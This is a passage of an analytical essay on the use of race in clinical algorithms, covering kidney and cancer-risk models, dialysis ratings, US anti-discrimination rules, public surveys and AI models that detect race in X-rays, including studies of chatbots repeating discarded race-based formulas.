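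Doctors who believe in inborn racial differences use race more in their practice. Healio's *Blaming health disparities on genetics, cultural attitudes exacerbates inequitable care* (2023) describes Okah and colleagues' analysis of a 2021 survey of 689 American family doctors. Those who attributed racial differences in health to genes or culture relied more on race in their practice. Those who attributed the differences to social conditions didn't rely on it more or less. In another survey, of 787 internists, those who saw race as biological were more likely to use it in decisions, while knowledge of genetics made no significant difference. These surveys can't show whether believing race is biological leads doctors to use it, or the reverse.

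Many doctors may not know when an algorithm uses race. *Feasibility of an Interactive, Iterative Zoom-Based Anti-Racism Course for Academic Neurology Faculty* reports that before the course, about two dozen neurologists correctly identified whether medical algorithms included race only 25% of the time on average. The figure ranged from 4% to 79% depending on the algorithm. Users are unlikely to learn anything about race from a calculation hidden in software. The use of race in the kidney equation was more visible, because many American laboratories printed two results side by side, one labelled for African American patients.

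Teaching can make people more aware of the issue. *Reassessing the Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* describes an hour-long session on the kidney equation for 55 medical students. Their average self-rated awareness of race in clinical algorithms rose from 2.7 to 3.7 out of 5. The study had no comparison group, and students are likely to report knowing more about a subject right after a session on it. *Challenging Race-Based Medicine Through Historical Education About the Social Construction of Race* cites a better-controlled experiment by Tawa, in which a ten-minute video challenging the biological validity of race reduced essentialism compared with a video about stereotyping.

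### Language models and discarded formulas

Chatbots can spread race-based formulas that medical societies have dropped, and unlike an equation, they can add an explanation in words. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave a race-based formula for kidney function even though the question didn't mention race, and justified it by claiming racial differences in muscle mass. All the models wrongly described racial differences in skin thickness. Yet almost all of them answered that race is a social construct when asked about its genetic basis.

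The researchers marked the muscle explanation as false, which was too harsh given the evidence for it. The formulas were also out of date, so a user who followed them would have got a different result from the one a laboratory now reports.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly race affected such answers. They invented 20,000 patients with randomly chosen age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or White), and asked three language models to estimate each patient's filtration rate. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the 2009 kidney equation to each model's answers to find its implied race factor.

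| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| MDRD equation, 1999 | 1.212 |
| CKD-EPI equation, 2009 | 1.159 |
| CKD-EPI equation, 2021 | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

Han and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had a stronger racial bias than the 2009 equation. But its race factor is close to that of the MDRD equation, which appears in two decades of medical writing, so the model may have reproduced an older formula. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, compared with 92.7 from the 2021 equation, so they would have misled doctors about patients of both races.

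All three models are now old, and no one seems to have published comparable tests of the models in use at the end of 2026. Research on somewhat newer models gives mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are both from early 2025. o3-mini misrepresented the racial distribution of patients in 14 of 18 medical conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4. The two newer models tended to overrepresent Black patients in conditions stereotypically associated with them.

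*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found little sign of racial differences in the diagnostic accuracy of text-only versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 108 comparisons between racial groups, four showed significant differences, none of them for GPT-5. About five would look significant by chance even if race made no difference. But equal diagnostic accuracy doesn't show that a model has stopped using race-based formulas.

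A more relevant benchmark from Stanford researchers uses 167 items to test whether models can detect harmful race-based reasoning in a medical answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* lists it as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. That is encouraging, but the 2023 answers suggest that recognizing such reasoning is a different skill from avoiding it.

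### How decisions could create their own evidence

Using a racial category can create evidence for it only if the resulting decisions worsen a group's outcomes and those outcomes enter the data that people use to justify the category. In the usual example, the kidney equation gives a Black patient a higher estimate of kidney function, which delays referral to a specialist. The disease gets worse in the meantime, and the next dataset shows Black patients' kidneys failing sooner.

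The equation did delay some patients' access to the transplant list, but the evidence that it affected referrals is weaker. According to Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, rates of referrals and visits to kidney specialists didn't change for Black patients or anyone else after Stanford's hospitals dropped race from the equation on 1 December 2021. This is evidence against a large effect, though it comes from only one health system, and an effect on the few patients near a cut-off might not show up in the overall rates.

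Late referral could make Black patients sicker without making the race factor larger the next time someone fitted the equation, because researchers estimated the factor by comparing creatinine with measured filtration, not by counting how many patients' kidneys later failed. But it could affect a model that predicts kidney failure. Suppose 10% of patients referred on time and 20% of those referred late develop kidney failure. If 30% of patients in both group A and group B are referred late, the rate is 13% in each group. If a rule based on race raises late referrals in group A to 60%, that group's rate rises to 16%, and a new model will have a coefficient of 3 percentage points for group A.

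The gap will shrink if a higher risk score gets people earlier treatment, and grow if it leads doctors to withhold treatment. One calculator for heart surgery put the risk of death from a bypass at 0.492% for a low-risk white patient and 0.586% for an otherwise identical Black patient. If that difference led surgeons to delay operating on Black patients until they were sicker, more would die after surgery, and the data would support the higher coefficient. But a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points probably would not often change a surgeon's decision.

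Lung norms could create a more direct loop, because researchers fit them to people with no diagnosed lung disease. Suppose healthy lungs in a group average 4.0 litres, and one person in ten has damage that has reduced their volume to 3.0. If doctors diagnose all of these people, researchers will leave them out and set the norm at 4.0. If a low norm causes doctors to miss them all, they will count as healthy, and the next norm will be 3.9. Nobody seems to have checked whether this has happened.

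Old race adjustments also remain in medical records. If a Black patient's unadjusted kidney estimate was 52, the 2009 equation raised it to 60, just above the range for chronic kidney disease. A developer who trains an AI model on such records is still using results that depended on race, even if the data has no race column.

Duster's clearest example of misleading data came from prisons. Black Americans were imprisoned at about three times the white rate in 1933 and seven times in 1990, a change far too fast for genes to explain. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 60% in Black Americans and 20% in white Americans. If the Black share of prisoners rises from 22% to 50%, and the rest are white, the allele's frequency among prisoners rises from 29% to 40%. A researcher who compared prisoners' DNA with everyone else's could then mistake a harmless allele for a cause of crime.

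### Labelling race or leaving it out

One reply to the charge that algorithms make race seem biological is that developers can keep race as an input and label it as a marker of unequal conditions. Benthall and Haynes recommend that any dataset with racial labels record who assigned them, when and in what circumstances. Duster wanted geneticists to accompany allele frequencies with a warning that differences between groups don't validate racial categories.

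Labels might help, since people in the 2013 experiment responded differently to different accounts of race, but nobody seems to have tested such labels on a medical equation. They also have to be accurate. Calling the kidney factor a marker of unequal conditions would have been misleading, because living conditions explain little of the difference in creatinine. A more accurate label would describe the factor as an average difference in a certain set of patients, with partly unknown causes.

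Another reply is that removing race from a model can hide inequality the model would otherwise show. Basu (2023), in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities*, accepts that using race may do harm but argues that it can also do good. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports similar warnings that dropping a strong predictor could unintentionally worsen disparities. In the polluted city described earlier, the risk of disease was 14% in group A and 8% in group B. If the groups were the same size, a model without race or exposure would predict 11% for everyone, and officials who saw only those predictions could not tell that group A was at higher risk.

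Keeping the coefficient could also lead officials to see A's extra 6 points as normal. Healio quotes a warning that using race without recognizing its social context can make poor health seem inevitable. But the city can find the problem without race in the formula by recording race separately, comparing how many people in each group fall ill, and then testing the air where they live.

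## What happens to accuracy and fairness when race is left out?

A model without race gives the same risk estimate to everyone whose other inputs match. If risk still differs by race among those people, the estimate is too low for one group and too high for another. The economist Charles Manski and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a doctor who wants the best outcome for each patient should therefore use race whenever it adds information, whatever causes the difference.

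Suppose that missing a case of a disease does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary test. For a patient whose risk is *p*, testing is then worth

19*p* − (1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 1

where the unit is the harm of one unnecessary test. Testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. Suppose also that, among patients with the same age and symptoms, the risk is 8% in group A and 4% in group B. If the groups are the same size, a race-free model puts everyone at 6%, so the doctor tests everyone. For 100 people in each group, this is worth 60 in A and −20 in B, a total of 40. A doctor who knew each patient's group would test only A and gain 60. The extra 20 comes from sparing 96 healthy people in B a test, at the cost of missing four cases.

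The argument holds if the estimated risks are correct, the model predicts the outcome that matters, and using race does no harm of its own. Even then, the gain may be small. As in the earlier drug example, knowing a patient's group changes only some decisions, mostly for patients near the threshold, who have little to gain or lose. In diabetes screening, Madison Coots and colleagues found that adding race made the risk estimates substantially more accurate, but most people got the same recommendation with or without it, and the others gained little from the change.

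### Predicting whether a cancer returns

Real models have to estimate these risks from limited data. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California after surgery for colorectal cancer. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

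The researchers compared a model that ignored race with one that included it and let the effect of race vary with cancer stage. They set a low cut-off of 5% risk because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary check-up. In the table, a missed recurrence means that the cancer returned in a patient the model rated below 5%, and a false alarm means that it did not return in a patient rated above 5%.

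| Group | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | False alarms without race | False alarms with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may make predictions worse for minority patients and lead to inappropriate care. The missed recurrences support this, but the overall share missed was nearly the same without race (7.2%) as with it (7.3%). Based on the size of each group, adding race would catch about ten more recurrences among minority patients and miss about ten more among White patients.

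Other measures were mixed. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race largely corrected this but made the model slightly worse at ranking Black patients by risk, with a C statistic of 0.76 instead of 0.79. A measure that weighs recurrences caught against false alarms improved for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely scored better than any of the models. The samples were small. Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, so the drop from 10.0% to 1.6% means roughly one missed case instead of six.

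Two models that let the effect of every input differ by race performed worse overall. They had to estimate many coefficients from a few hundred people in each minority group, and their predictions for Asian patients were much too extreme. Manski's argument assumes the doctor knows each group's risk, but when a group is small, an estimate made only from its members can be further from the truth than an average across everyone.

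### When one group's records are worse

Race can also improve a model by indicating how reliable another input is, such as a patient's family history of cancer. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the availability and completeness of family history differed significantly by race, ethnicity and preferred language.

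*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tests how leaving out race affects predictions of colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly larger share of Black participants developed it within ten years.

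Among White participants, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer. Among Black participants, there was almost no association (0.98 times). A model without race applied the same factor, 1.26, to everyone, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. A model with race could weight family history differently in each group. It also estimated that Black participants without a reported family history had 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants.

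The model with race ranked people only slightly better overall, with a C statistic of 0.613 instead of 0.606. But it changed who counted as high-risk. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest estimates, compared with 66.1% under the race-free model. The cancer rates imply that about 72% of the people who developed the disease were Black, which is closer to the figure from the model with race.

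Zink and colleagues attribute the result partly to under-reporting of family history, but under-reporting can't explain most of it. Suppose that 12% of a group have an affected relative, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%, and only half of them report it. The other 94% of the group would include the 6% who have an affected relative but didn't report it, so their average risk would be 1.06%. People who reported a family history would still have 1.9 times the risk of those who didn't. For family history to be useless as a predictor, many people who reported it would have to be mistaken, for example about which cancer a relative had, or something else would have to differ between the groups. The result held up when the researchers adjusted for income, education and insurance, and when they treated "don't know" answers differently. The model with race therefore fits these data better, but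 the reason is uncertain.

A smaller study, *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, also suggests that the usual predictors work differently in different groups. Race was not a significant predictor in its model for the whole sample (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.54). But its separate models for European Americans and African Americans shared only two predictors, and family history was a predictor only in the European American model. A developer who tested only whether to add a race coefficient would have missed these differences.

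Better records would help more than a race coefficient. If the clinic asks every patient carefully about their relatives, the model depends less on race to identify which patients' answers to discount.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

More accurate predictions can be harmful if the outcome in the data is biased. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an older brief from the US health policy organization, describes an algorithm that was meant to find patients with complex health needs but predicted healthcare costs instead. Black patients had lower costs, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care, so they were sicker than White patients with the same score.

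When a model uses predicted cost to judge how much care patients need, adding race would make it less fair to groups with poorer access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the one in group A costs $6,000 a year and the one in group B costs $8,000, because members of group A find it harder to see a doctor. A model without race might predict $7,000 for both. Adding race would let it predict both costs correctly, so a programme that first helps patients with the highest predicted costs would choose the patient from group B.

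Hospital admission has a similar problem, because it reflects a doctor's decision as well as the patient's illness. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models for emergency patients with and without race. It concluded that including race without full data on living conditions could make models underestimate the probability of admission for some groups. It suggests that race may be more useful for checking a model's fairness than for making predictions. That seems sensible when the outcome is a human decision, since a model that predicts such decisions accurately will also reproduce any bias in them. The suggestion is less persuasive for an outcome like cancer, though cancer records can miss people who rarely see a doctor.

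When racial categories are broad, adding race to a model can make its estimates less accurate for some of the people in them. Suppose half the people in the Asian category have a 6% risk of a disease and the other half have a 14% risk, while a race-free model gives them all 8%. A model with race would raise the estimate to 10%, their average. This reduces the error for the second half from 6 points to 4, but doubles it for the first half from 2 points to 4. Khor and colleagues put Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients in one category and excluded multiracial patients because there were too few. Their model with race has no coefficient for someone who belongs to two groups.

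The National Academies recommend more detailed categories and direct measures of the factors race stands in for. Their 2025 report states that nobody should rely on a person's race to predict their health, but also that removing race from clinical tools requires carefully evaluating the trade-offs. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the first is too sweeping if it covers estimates of probability. Including race in Zink and colleagues' model, without assuming that it determines a person's health, brought the estimates closer to the observed cancer rates in both groups.

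### What medical societies decided

Medical societies have responded to these trade-offs in different ways. The table shows how race changed the estimate in five tools and how that change could affect care.

| Tool | Effect of race on the estimate | Possible effect on care | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of heart attack and stroke | Higher for Black patients | More statins | Race removed |
| Chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lower for Black and Hispanic women | More repeat caesareans | Race removed |
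| Risk of urinary infection in children | Lower for Black children | Fewer tests | Race removed |
| Risk of death after chest surgery | Higher for Black patients | Fewer or later operations | Race kept |
| Risk of bone fracture | Lower for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients | Less treatment to strengthen bones | Race kept |

KFF points out that the use of race in the former heart-risk calculator could lead doctors to prescribe too many statins to Black patients. The fracture calculator still uses race, which can lead to less treatment for minority patients. The societies therefore did not simply remove race wherever it reduced these patients' treatment.

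The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean shows how much a race coefficient could matter. KFF's older brief reports that the calculator lowered the estimated chance of success by 67% for Black women and 68% for Hispanic women. KFF seems to have misread the coefficients, −0.671 and −0.680, which apply to the logarithm of the odds and roughly halve the odds. A woman with a 70% chance of success would have had about a 54% chance if she were Black or Hispanic. That drop is smaller than KFF reported but still large enough to influence a doctor's advice.

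The past success rates behind those coefficients also depended partly on doctors, who decide when to give up on labour and operate. If they gave up sooner with Black women, the coefficients would partly reflect that habit rather than a difference in the women themselves. Whether a patient breaks a bone or dies after surgery also depends on earlier care, but much less on a doctor's judgement at the time. The argument that including race improves accuracy is therefore stronger for the two calculators that kept it.

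The two societies that kept race were concerned about accuracy for underserved patients, but bone specialists disagree about whether to keep it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi list the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's task force on fracture calculators among the bodies that recommended revising or removing race. They also found that none of the seven main policy documents from medical societies cited the computer science literature on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists also rarely cited medical research. In three years of papers at the main conference on fairness in algorithms, only 1.32% of citations were to leading medical journals.

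The American Academy of Pediatrics removed race from its urinary-infection calculation after calling for an end to race-based medicine in 2022. A Philadelphia-area coalition formed in 2023 aimed to remove race adjustments from 15 common tools, according to Children's Hospital Association's *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (2024). AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that twelve health systems in the area agreed to stop using race adjustments in four algorithms. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

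Changing a formula doesn't necessarily change what doctors do. New York hospitals that reviewed the caesarean calculator found that staff rarely used it, but race still often influenced how they counselled women, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare*. Of the eight New York institutions that had chosen to change their lung-function tests, five were still planning the change in 2024. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (2023) lists other obstacles, including a lack of data for modelling alternatives and the difficulty of changing clinicians' habits.

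### Neighbourhood instead of race

Some developers have replaced race with measures of living conditions. The American Heart Association's newer heart-risk equations, called PREVENT, omit race but can include a deprivation score for the patient's postcode. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) similarly recommends tools that account for social and environmental factors instead of treating race as a stand-in for biology.

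How well a postcode replaces race depends on why the groups differ. Suppose the polluted and clean districts have different postcodes in the version of the earlier city where clinics also treat group A later. The true risks are 22% for A and 20% for B in the polluted districts, and 7% and 5% in the clean ones. A model with only the postcode would predict 21.5% in the polluted districts and 5.7% in the clean ones, so it would be off by at most 1.5 points. A model with neither race nor postcode would predict 12% for everyone. The postcode captures the effect of pollution almost perfectly but misses the effect of late treatment, which depends on the patient's group rather than where they live.

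Real postcodes are less informative because everyone in a district gets the same deprivation score, including a well-paid surgeon who lives in a poor area. Postcodes can also bring race back into a model. In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) point out that postcodes and spending patterns often act as proxies for race in credit scoring. They recommend keeping all potentially relevant variables at first, including sensitive ones, so that developers can examine how a model treats each group. For a medical model, whether a postcode measures a condition that affects health matters more than whether it correlates with race.

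### Rating dialysis centres

Removing race can also change how well hospitals and clinics appear to perform. In July 2025, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and most patients with kidney failure, stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used these data to rate dialysis centres by how many of their patients die.

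Researchers led by Kalli Koukounas Green used records from 6,895 dialysis centres between 2017 and 2020 to calculate what could happen if race were left out of mortality calculations. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that, with no change in care, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved to a better category, as did nearly 22% of those with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved to a worse category.

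The ratings compare actual deaths with the number a model predicts from a centre's mix of patients. In the United States, Black patients tend to survive longer on dialysis than White patients, so a model that includes race predicts fewer deaths at a centre with many Black patients. Suppose such a centre has 18 deaths in a year. If the model predicts 15 deaths with race and 18 without it, the centre's death rate is 20% higher than predicted when race is included, but the centre looks average when race is left out.

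Centres that served more disadvantaged patients generally had worse ratings when the model included race, and that gap nearly disappeared when race was left out. If the centre in the example gives poor care, leaving out race could harm patients, because three excess deaths don't show up in its rating. But if its patients died because they were poor and lived in bad housing, including race worsened the centre's rating for conditions it couldn't control. The race-free rating would then be fairer, though only because leaving out race happens to offset the missing data on poverty.

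It is not yet clear how Medicare will calculate future ratings. The immediate danger is that doctors and patients will mistake a better rating for better care. Medicare could reduce that risk by publishing both versions of the ratings for the years when it has the data.

### US rules on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes, and since May 2025 a federal rule under it has specifically covered discrimination through clinical decision tools. Hospitals and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but the rule does not ban race as an input. It covers paper flowcharts as well as software, but only for decisions that affect patient care, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions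 to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

The rule still applies, although in October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The US health department said in June that the other provisions "remain in force" (HHS, 2026), and its civil rights office has promised to keep enforcing protections against racial discrimination. How actively it will check decision tools is uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported before the deadline that the department had removed several online compliance guides and was undergoing a major reorganization.

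In July 2026, HHS separately weakened another protection by removing parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. Federal regulations had interpreted Title VI to cover disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one race more than another, even unintentionally. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change seven months earlier to carry out an executive order. HHS (2026) says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change affects only Title VI, under which individuals already could not sue over disparate impact.

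The July change matters most for race-free models. A model with a race coefficient treats people differently by race, so a challenge to it does not depend on disparate impact. A race-free model that misses more recurrences among Hispanic patients than among White patients, as Khor and colleagues' did, is a typical case of disparate impact. A hospital worried about lawsuits or investigations now has more reason to choose the race-free model, even if the model with race would serve some minority patients better. The rule on decision tools may still cover unequal errors, but how the health department will interpret the rule is unclear.

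### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that the public is more willing than many medical societies to accept the use of race. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. Among respondents, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in a clinical calculator, and 87.9% were comfortable if their doctor explained the reason. Only 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity in clinical decisions.

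Respondents liked postcode, the most common replacement for race, less than race itself, and only 47.1% were comfortable with it as a predictor. For lung tests, 40.0% preferred separate norms for each race and 28.2% preferred a race-averaged norm. In another survey of 66 US lung specialists, 9% recommended separate norms and 64% preferred averaged ones.

In a nationally representative survey of 1,750 US adults by James Diao and colleagues, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. The wording of the first option probably drew more support than a direct question about race would have, because few patients want a doctor to ignore information. But the two surveys used different questions and got similar results, so the general acceptance of using race seems real.

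People who accept the use of race in an algorithm may still find that its categories don't fit them. Between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents in the international survey, depending on the algorithm, did not see themselves represented in the categories it offered. A survey cannot show whether including race improves a prediction. But it can give doctors who remove race to preserve patients' trust a reason to check whether their patients distrust its use, and give doctors who keep race a reason to explain why.

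### Race in X-rays and vital signs

Even without a race input, a model may detect race in medical images. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that AI models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Differences in body size, breast density and disease did not explain the result. The models still did much better than chance after the researchers filtered or degraded the images so heavily that people could see little in them.

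*Bias in vital signs* (2025) reports that machine learning models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from basic vital signs alone, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

As with the genetic clusters, many weak clues can add up to an accurate guess about race without any of them being important to health. Here the clues also need not be inherited, so a computer's ability to detect race in the body does not mean that race must be biological.

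Some of the clues may come from outside the body. In 2024 William Lotter found that models' predictions of race from chest X-rays depended partly on how staff took and processed the images, including the contrast and the field of view. If one hospital treats mostly Black patients and another mostly White patients, and they use different machines, a model could learn to predict race by recognizing the machine. Other clues may come from living conditions, because years of polluted air or physical work can affect the lungs and bones.

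Measuring devices can also create a racial difference in the data. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. KFF's older brief reports that these devices are three times as likely to miss low oxygen levels in Black patients as in White patients. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient both have a true oxygen level of 88%, but the device shows 92% for the Black patient and 89% for the White patient. If the dataset also contains oxygen levels from blood samples, the gap between a patient's device reading and blood sample is a clue to their skin colour, even though both patients' lungs are working equally well.

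As with a race coefficient, it would take direct genetic evidence to show that inherited differences explain a model's ability to recognize race. A useful first test is whether the model can still do so at a hospital with different equipment and patients, and among people with similar living conditions. If it can, that would rule out some of the other explanations.

A model that can infer race from an image doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease, because images contain a lot of information that has no effect on a particular diagnosis. Developers can look for harm by comparing the model's errors across groups, but few do. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review of 84 studies of decision tools for surgery, only five of which reported any analysis of equity.
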